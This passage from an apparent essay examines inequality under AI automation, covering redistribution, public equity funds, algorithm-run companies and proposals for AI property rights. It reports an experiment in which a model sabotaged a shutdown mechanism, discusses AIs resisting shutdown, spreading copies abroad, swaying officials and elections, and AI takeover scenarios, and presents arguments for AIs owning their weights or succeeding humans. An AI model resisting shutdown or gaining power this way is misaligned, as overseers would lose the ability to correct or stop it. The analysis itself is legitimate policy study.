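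A high tax helps the poorer half only if the government passes the money on. If a ruler taxed capital income at 40 per cent and kept three-quarters of the revenue for his supporters, the poorer half would get 4.96, less than they would get under a 10 per cent tax with the revenue shared honestly.

The capital also has to stay where the government can tax it. Under the earlier formula, if taxable income moves easily (ε = 3), transfers to the poorer half would be 2.9 at a 10 per cent tax rate and only 3.5 at 40 per cent, so a government that could quadruple the rate might still struggle to help anyone by doing so.

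### Whether the inequality would last

Writers on this question disagree largely because they expect different people to control the government. A widely read essay on the blog No Set Gauge, later revised for *The Intelligence Curse*, argued that money will buy more after AI than it does now. Today the rich often can't hire the best people. Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had far more money for most of its history, but SpaceX pulled far ahead. If the best engineer is an AI that anyone can pay to copy, this obstacle disappears. Poor but talented people would also lose their usual way to catch up with the rich.

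The essay assumes, as *The Intelligence Curse* does, that governments will care less about people whose work they don't need. It also doubts that voters would choose radical redistribution, since large falls in inequality have usually followed wars, revolutions, collapsed states or plagues. But that history is a fairly weak guide to what voters would do, because most societies in it weren't democracies and none had machines that could do everyone's work.

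Trammell reaches a similar conclusion from economics, although he thinks the same reasoning was wrong about the past. If a few people own all the wells in a desert and each digs more to get richer, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. Capital has behaved similarly because machines need workers, so when the rich saved more, returns fell and wages rose. Robots that could do all the work would stay useful however many there were. Capital's share of income, which has mostly been between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries, would then rise towards 100 per cent.

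Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell thinks income inequality could reach 0.95 under full automation, partly because much of what poorer people own is housing, which robots do not need. Inequality would then keep growing, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors.

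Unlike the essay on No Set Gauge, Trammell assumes that democracy could survive the end of useful work. If it did, he thinks voters would find redistribution easier, because they would no longer need to reward effort and because people see inherited income as less deserved. He expects the main obstacle to be competition between countries. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by sending all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. If it earns 100 per cent, this will happen within a year. He therefore thinks that little short of a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital would keep inequality from becoming extreme.

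His confidence in democracy is the weaker part of the argument. He suggests that people who are no longer needed for production could keep some power because they could still cause destruction. A reader who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that a weapon such as an engineered virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state run by machines. Such a weapon would also give rulers a reason to control the population more tightly. That objection seems right, so democracy would need better protection.

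Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) replies to the No Set Gauge essay and is more hopeful about voters. He thinks governments may well require AI systems to obey them rather than the companies that built them, or there may be so many powerful AI owners that no group could overthrow the government. In either case, normal democratic politics would continue, and voters who now oppose wealth taxes might change their minds once growth no longer depended on rewarding capitalists. A high enough tax would shrink the fortunes over time.

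Alexander assumes that an elected government keeps control of AI and that voters keep control of the government. But an AI that obeys the government could also serve a president who ignores elections, so government control of AI does not guarantee that voters control the government. The defeat of California's billionaire tax is only weak evidence against him, because most of those voters still had jobs and their state still needed the billionaires' income tax.

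Equal payments might not prevent inequality either. Alexander gives an example in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million the next year, while a friend who spends it all has only the next payment.

### Whether owners would pay to keep their customers

Owners may have a selfish reason to redistribute, since they need somebody to buy what they sell. Gilles Saint-Paul tests this idea with a model in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (IZA, 2025). In the model, everyone buys goods in the same order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each good has one owner with a cheap mass-production method. The method needs a fixed number of skilled staff whatever the volume, so it is profitable only if there are enough customers. When AI replaces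 the skilled staff, the owners save on wages, but the middle class that bought the luxuries disappears.

A tax on profits can pay for a basic income that brings some of these customers back. If ordinary people earn l from unskilled work, each good sells for p and costs c to make, and the tax rate is τ, the number of goods that people can afford is:

l / [p − τ(p − c)]

Suppose l is 100, p is 10 and c is 5. With no tax, people buy the first ten goods. The maker of the third good already sells to everyone, so he wants no tax. The maker of the twelfth good sells nothing, so he would like a tax of one-third. People could then afford exactly twelve goods, and he would keep two-thirds of his profit.

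The outcome depends on which owners have the most influence. If one luxury maker decides policy, he chooses a basic income large enough for people to buy his product. He would block AI to save the middle class only if the government could not collect enough tax. But if all the owners compete to pay politicians, the policy that gives them the highest total profit wins. In the example, total profit per customer is 50 with no tax and 40 with a tax of one-third. The makers of necessities can therefore outbid the others, and redistribution falls to zero.

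Saint-Paul assumes that owners dominate rulers, with complete control over policy, and that workers have no say. His result gives little reason to expect businesses to support a basic income just to keep their customers. People in the model also still earn wages. If l is zero, the formula gives zero goods at any tax rate, because the basic income comes from profits on sales to the same people who receive it. Full automation would therefore leave owners in this model no reason to pay ordinary people.

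### Remedies ordered by control over capital

In June 2026, Trammell and Ho compared how much control each remedy gives people over capital, leaving aside how much governments should redistribute. Philanthropy gives them none. Under a basic income, they control it only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A public fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves. With personal shareholdings, which Trammell and Ho call universal basic capital, people receive the dividends and votes directly.

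At the far end, citizens would own equipment fitted with kill switches, so they could shut down some production much as strikers do now. The order is not exact, because a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give people more control than millions of scattered shareholdings. Each remedy faces different dangers under the four arrangements:

| Remedy | Owners dominate | Rulers dominate | One group is both | Checks under law |
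|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Owners can stop giving | Rulers can redirect the gifts | The group can stop giving | Courts can enforce binding pledges |
| Basic income | Lobbyists can cut it | Rulers can withhold it from critics | The group can end it | Voters can defend it |
| Public fund | Owners can deny it votes | Rulers can spend it on supporters | It adds to the group's wealth | Voters can claim the dividends |
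| Personal shares | Owners can dilute them | Rulers can confiscate them | The group can do either | Courts can protect them |
| Kill switches | Owners can build machines without them | Police can take them | The group can disable them | They add danger for little gain |

Philanthropy could involve enormous sums. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth about $114 billion the day after the offering, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges are not legally binding. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy. Spending rules for foundations might not help much either. American foundations typically have to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, but one that earned 30 per cent a year would still grow by more than a fifth annually.

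A basic income leaves people free to buy shares if they want more security. Trammell and Ho give three reasons the state might provide the shares instead. People may save too little. A few owners with armies of robots could threaten everyone, including people who had saved. The state can also manage large investments more cheaply than millions of individuals.

Public funds have attracted the most political interest. In June 2026 Donald Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). The same article reports that OpenAI was ready to donate shares to a public fund, while Anthropic stayed out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that each leading company give 5 per cent (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Senator Bernie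 Sanders wanted a fund worth $7 trillion that would hold 50 per cent of the major companies (Cameron, 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*).

Five per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic would have been worth about $117 billion in November, enough for a single payment of about $350 to each American. Sanders's fund would be far larger, holding about $20,000 per person, and if it earned 3 per cent it could pay each person about $600 a year. Neither payment would replace a wage at today's prices, though both could grow with the companies.

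Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that public stakes have civic benefits that critics overlook. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government that owned AI companies would have a reason never to let them fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation. Both worries are serious, because a government that profits from a few companies loses money when it restrains them. A large stake could therefore weaken a country's legal checks and move it towards having a single group that both owns and rules. Norway reduces this danger by investing its oil fund in thousands of foreign companies.

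A fund would also need voting rights if its purpose was control. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic but cannot elect any directors, although Anthropic's need for their computers gives them leverage that a public fund would lack. Even dividends depend on politics. Alaska's fund has paid residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

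Personal shares are harder to take away than a yearly payment, at least where courts are independent. A legislature can usually cut a payment by an ordinary vote, but it must compensate people whose property it takes. People can still lose their shares by selling them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold their vouchers for very little. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling as one way to prevent this, but such limits would also stop people from selling their shares to raise money in an emergency.

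Kill switches are the most direct substitute for strikes, and Trammell and Ho accept that they would bring immense risks if badly designed. A group of owners could blackmail everyone else, and a thief or a hacker could shut down a hospital. The switches would also lose their value quickly if new machines didn't have them. If the government fitted one to every existing machine, and the total number of machines then doubled each year with no switches on the new ones, only an eighth would have a switch after three years.

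## If AI systems hold wealth and humans hold office

The remedies so far assume that people own the machines, directly or through a government. AI systems could also come to hold wealth themselves while people go on filling the parliaments and ministries. Owners and rulers would then be entirely different beings, and they could not close the gap by marrying into each other's families, as some British landowners did. How much this would matter depends on what the AI can do with the wealth:

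| What the AI does | Example | Who can take the assets away |
|---|---|---|
| Produces value for an owner | Claude writes code, and the customer pays Anthropic | Nobody needs to, because the AI never has them |
| Controls assets in practice | An AI manager runs a company's bank account | The company's human owners |
| Owns assets in law | An AI sells a vaccine design and keeps the payment | Only a court or a government |

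An AI that managed a large enough fortune would already belong to the economic elite, because controlling wealth counts as well as owning it.

### What the law allows

In 2026 an AI system is the property of the company that made it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the system cannot make an enforceable contract, and that its owner may delete it or take anything it earns. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires company directors to be natural persons. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

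Software can come closer to running a company than these rules suggest. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members can let a computer program carry out their collective decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that ordinary company law already lets autonomous code control a legal entity. Another scholar, Lynn LoPucki, wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime.

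*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) instead proposes a new kind of company, because AIs are hard to hold accountable. An AI can copy itself, hand work to other companies' models and vanish when the job is done, so the victim of a fraud may never learn which AI committed it. People would own the proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public register would list its owners.

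An AI manager would hold the A-corp's digital key, and any transaction signed with that key would bind the company. The manager could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Arbel and colleagues expect this arrangement to make AIs behave better, because an AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal and would lose some of both if the company had to pay damages. They think governments should eventually require AIs that act in public to work through A-corps.

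The human owner of an A-corp could still take out all its money as dividends and close it. But an owner with a very productive AI manager might prefer to pay the AI a kind of salary, by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. AIs could start to accumulate wealth this way without any law giving them property rights.

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would lead to an AI oligarchy. They reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that develop the technology. This is only partly reassuring, since the same companies could own most of the A-corps. Arbel and colleagues also think governments could tax A-corps heavily, because AIs may not want leisure and so would not work less when taxed. But a business made of software could move to a lower-tax country more easily than most businesses, which would give it a high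 ε in the earlier formula. A government could limit this by taxing whatever the business sold in its territory.

### The case for letting AIs own property

Salib and Goldstein would go further and let AIs own property. They mainly worry about violent conflict between humans and AIs whose goals differ from ours. A company that finds such an AI has good reason to switch it off or reprogram it, and the AI has good reason to resist, because either would stop it from pursuing its goals.

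They describe this as a game. If both sides attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If both leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

A law against deleting AIs would not reliably prevent this. It would benefit AIs but burden humans, so AIs would expect humans to repeal it if the burden grew too large. Contracts could work better because both sides gain from them. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges give each side slightly more than the 5,000 gained from a surprise attack. AIs would need property rights to keep what they earned, and the right to sue people who harmed them.

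The calculation gives gains in the distant future the same weight as gains today. If future gains are discounted, more exchanges can make up the difference only when the discount is small, although Salib and Goldstein say they generally would. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the two sides could trade for ever and never gain more than 3,000. With one exchange a day, each side would have to value next year's trade at more than about 80 per cent of this year's, which seems achievable. With one a month, the figure is about 99 per cent. The argument therefore works only if trade is frequent or very valuable, as Salib and Goldstein expect. Even then, each side would do best to attack if it expected the other to.

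Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she is better off hiring an accountant for $300 because she can bill $500 in that time. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better with robots. But if the AI was short of electricity, which people also need, it might do better by taking the electricity and letting the people starve. More capable AIs might end such a shortage by building power plants.

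Peace might leave humans with very little. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between humans and AIs that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, they could expect 72 per cent from war and humans only 8 per cent. Peace would still be possible, but humans might have to accept as little as 8 per cent.

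In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that people might keep an advantage in producing some goods, and that industries whose costs fall quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy. These are reasons to expect people to keep earning money, but they do not show that people would keep most of the property, since someone can earn a steady wage for life while owning a shrinking share of the country's wealth.

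Others support AI property for different reasons. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* presents property and contract rights as the groundwork for growth that could make people as much richer by 2100 as they became between 1800 and 1975. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs have an inalienable right to own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they need to exist. An AI whose survival was secure would have less reason to risk a violent takeover. But this right would also take away the simplest way to stop a dangerous AI, which is to turn off its computers.

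*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) warns against independent AI wealth. An AI's investments can affect any number of people, while a medical decision it makes for one person mostly affects that person. AIs with enough assets could together move markets, influence politics or keep resources from human use. The paper advises caution even about letting an AI manage someone else's property, because managing can turn into owning fairly quickly.

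### Whether AIs would keep paying taxes

Some supporters of AI property rights argue that people's future income, whether from shares or a basic income, depends on AIs having a stake in the law. AIs that can own things and make contracts would want courts to protect property, so they would have a reason to preserve the system that pays human shareholders and pensioners.

Workers support retired people in a similar way. Roughly a fifth of a well-paid American's income may go to older people, most of whom she has never met. She pays because it is easier than breaking the law or leaving the country where she earns her living, though she might leave if the tax took 99 per cent. AIs might likewise accept a moderate tax. Humans also start out with the factories, the power contracts and most of the money, so an AI that left to build its own economy in a desert would fall behind those that stayed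 and rented what they needed.

Critics answer that the tax has to be politically as well as economically sustainable. A government that depended on AIs instead of its citizens' work and taxes could gradually become less responsive to their needs, even if the constitution never changed. The American government can regulate a company as large as Apple, but so far it has done so in an economy that needs workers.

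Unlike today's workers, AIs would not expect to need a pension themselves. They could also avoid the tax without breaking the law or moving abroad, by hiring lawyers to challenge it or persuading officials to lower it. People would have less leverage once AIs had bought or built their own factories, much as a mining company loses its leverage over a government once it has dug the mine.

Still, the critics' claim that political power must follow economic power is too strong, since Japan's samurai governed richer merchants for well over a century. The comparison with pensions shows that AIs could afford to support people and might find it convenient to do so for some time. But people would have little protection if AIs also gained influence over the tax rate.

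### Why owning everything at the start may not be enough

A more pessimistic argument is that people would gradually lose control of an AI economy even if they owned all of it at first and nobody used force. The usual comparison is with British landowners, who could have paid for industrialisation but let others grow rich from it. There are five main reasons to expect something similar with AI.

New technology creates new kinds of assets. A landowner in 1780 held farmland, but most of the later growth came from factories and railways. The fastest growth may likewise come from assets that today's company owners don't hold because they don't exist yet.

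An investor might try to avoid this by buying a small piece of everything. But index funds hold mainly large, established companies, and a new business may grow very big before outsiders can buy its shares. If the business needs little outside money, its founders can keep most of the shares. As long as the law requires every company to have human owners, these founders would at least be people.

Owners also can't capture all the value that renters get from their property. Under feudalism, a landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could take most of the surplus as rent. He had much less idea what a cotton mill on the same land would earn, so the mill owner kept more of the profit. People who rented computers to AIs would have the same problem, because the AIs would know far better than the owners what using the computers was worth.

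Rapid growth then makes the original fortunes a smaller part of the total, unless their owners capture all the new wealth.

Burnham observed that owners often have little control over the people who run their companies. A shareholder in 500 companies cannot follow what each is doing. AI managers would work faster and know more than any shareholder, so people might lose control of the economy well before they lost legal ownership of it.

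All five reasons become weaker if engineers can build AIs that reliably want what their owners want. The industrialists who overtook the landowners were working for themselves. If every manager and inventor in Lancashire had wanted only to enrich the Duke of Westminster, far fewer of them would have made fortunes of their own. How much wealth AIs come to hold may therefore depend more on whether engineers can build such AIs than on property law.

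### How fast the human share would shrink

Suppose that people lose 1 per cent of their share of all wealth to AIs in each round of investment. After n rounds, they hold 0.99ⁿ of their original share, so it halves in about 69 rounds. If each round took a month, this would take less than six years.

But this assumes that AIs gain 1 per cent of everything people own, including their old houses and farms. The argument about landlords and mill owners only implies that AIs would get part of the new wealth. If wealth grows by a factor of G in each round and a fraction ℓ of the growth on people's assets leaks to AIs, the human share is multiplied by:

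[1 + (1 − ℓ)(G − 1)] / G

With a 1 per cent leak and wealth that doubles each round, this is 0.995. The human share then takes about 138 doublings to halve, by which time total wealth would have grown by a factor of more than 10⁴¹. The economy would run out of planets first. A leak of 1 per cent is therefore nothing to worry about, but a larger leak is:

| Part of new wealth that leaks to AIs | Doublings until the human share halves | Human wealth by then, compared with the start |
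|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | More than 10⁴¹ times |
| 10% | 13.5 | About 5,800 times |
| 25% | 5.2 | About 18 times |
| 50% | 2.4 | About 2.7 times |

New businesses have often taken a large part of the gains from new technology, so the lower rows may be more realistic if AIs can found companies and keep the profits. In every row, people are richer than before even though their share has fallen by half. British landowners who leased out land for mines and railways also did well from changes that reduced their power as a group. A person whose wealth could grow eighteenfold has little reason to give that up just to preserve humanity's share. But these figures are averages, and people who own almost nothing would gain very little.

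The formula leaves out saving, which could matter more than leakage. Suppose AIs start with only 1 per cent of all wealth and every investment earns 20 per cent a year. People spend half their returns, while AIs reinvest all of theirs. The AIs would own half of all wealth after about 53 years, although people would be about 150 times richer. A tax that took half of the AIs' returns would keep their share at 1 per cent. So people's share of the wealth would depend heavily on whether their governments could still tax the AIs.

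### Whether people could rule over richer AIs

The rich and the rulers at first seem different under the test of persons, because AIs hold the wealth and people hold the offices. The test becomes harder to apply if officials rely on AI for nearly everything. An AI adviser is not a ruler as long as the minister can refuse its advice. But if ministers always sign what AIs draft, the AIs are making the binding decisions and belong to the ruling class too.

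People and wealthy AIs could share many aims, including peace, reliable courts and growth. They would probably disagree about taxes, and about who gets electricity and land if these are scarce. AIs might also want to copy or improve themselves freely. Salib and Goldstein would deny them the right to do either, because a sudden rise in the number or ability of AIs could make an attack worthwhile.

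The outcome of such a disagreement would depend first on force. The samurai could confiscate a merchant's fortune because the merchants had no army. Humans would be in a position like the samurai's if human soldiers, or weapons that reliably obeyed human officials, could shut down an AI's computers. Their position would be much worse if AIs operated the weapons and sided with the AIs that owned the wealth.

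Nobody knows how likely AIs would be to side with one another. The AI that manages a fortune and the AI that flies a drone could be copies of the same model. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Some models may therefore treat a copy's survival as partly their own. But the warning also said that they would never run again, and they may have been responding to its more dramatic wording. Neither explanation would show that copies with different jobs and assets would cooperate.

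People could also deter an attack by AIs even if they couldn't win a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs much more than people. An off switch that worked only some of the time could also deter an attack, because an AI that attacked would risk losing everything.

AI systems may be more likely to gain power by advising officials than by force, because officials would welcome the advice. If a finance ministry used AI to set the tax on AI-run companies, its adviser would have a stake in the result. The ministry could ask a second AI from another developer to check the work, which would help unless both were biased toward lower taxes. Officials would also worry about losing investment, as they do with human owners.

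Wealthy AIs might try to influence elections with money. An AI has no political rights of its own in the United States, but a company does. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling, which affirmed that freedom of speech applies to corporations. An AI manager could therefore spend an American-owned company's money on political advertising, unless the owners or a new law stopped it.

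Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AIs from investing in political influence or weapons. A ban on political spending might conflict with *Citizens United* if it applied to human-owned companies, though a court could decide that spending is not speech when no person chose it. Salib argued in a 2024 article that AI output is not protected speech. Even a valid ban would be hard to enforce against an AI that gave officials useful free advice or hired thousands of people in a closely contested district.

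### Whether AIs would be safe from their rulers

AIs with money but no votes would resemble the rich minorities that Amy Chua described. A politician could promise to seize their assets without losing any AI votes. Salib and Goldstein point out that many immigrants and foreign companies have secure contracts and property without the right to vote. Few governments tax them heavily enough to make these rights worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. But AIs might have no home government to complain on their behalf, as foreign companies usually do, and no home country to return to, as immigrants often do.

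Salib and Goldstein themselves mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which singled out rich merchants of Jewish descent, made them surrender all their assets, and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. The Inquisition was independent enough to continue even though it was ruining the country's trade. A government's long-term interest in trading with AIs might not protect the AIs either, if part of the government profited from confiscation.

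AIs could be even more exposed to rulers than human owners are. Idi Amin lost the shopkeepers when he seized their shops, but a ruler who took an AI's business might also be able to take the AI, alter its goals and make it keep working. An AI could reduce this danger by keeping copies and assets in several countries, but this would make it harder for any ruler, good or bad, to tax it or shut it down.

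### Whether the AIs' gains count

So far, "who benefits" has meant which people benefit. If some AIs have lives that can go well or badly, their gains and losses matter too. An economy in which AIs did all the work and owned nothing might then be unjust, no matter how comfortable it made people.

Some advocates of AI rights compare capable AIs with human adults. To live well, an adult needs protection from pain, but she also needs to choose her work, spend her own money and make her own plans, all of which depend on economic rights. If AIs are like adults in the relevant ways, a rule against cruelty would not provide most of what they need.

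The comparison assumes that an AI system's welfare matters, but philosophers disagree about what that requires. Some think conscious experience is enough, while others also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain. Scientists also disagree about how consciousness arises, so an AI that pursues goals skilfully might have no experiences. Its wealth would then benefit only the people it traded with.

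Salib and Goldstein try to avoid this problem. Their case for AI property depends only on how AIs behave, and they think voters, who have shown little generosity towards animals on factory farms, would also accept it more readily. They add that if AIs do have welfare, freedom to pursue their own goals might serve it better than rules people wrote for them. But their approach gives AIs rights only where this makes people safer, so it would offer nothing to a weak AI that could suffer but posed no threat.

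Some people would welcome a gradual transfer of wealth and power to AIs. They argue that AIs may be our successors in the way that children are, and that loyalty to one's own species is no better a reason to keep control than an aristocrat's loyalty to his class. Opponents reply that whoever takes power usually approves of the result, so future AIs' approval would not show that the transfer was good. Parents also expect their children to care about them, and nobody can yet promise that AIs will care about us. Factory farming is another warning of how a more powerful species can treat a weaker one that it has no need to bargain with.

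People who agreed that AIs' interests matter would still have to decide how to count AIs. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection, and ask whether this is one agent or many. Giving each copy an equal claim to income would let an AI multiply its claim in seconds, which could leave people with almost nothing, but if all the copies shared one claim, a million beings with separate experiences might have to live on a single income.
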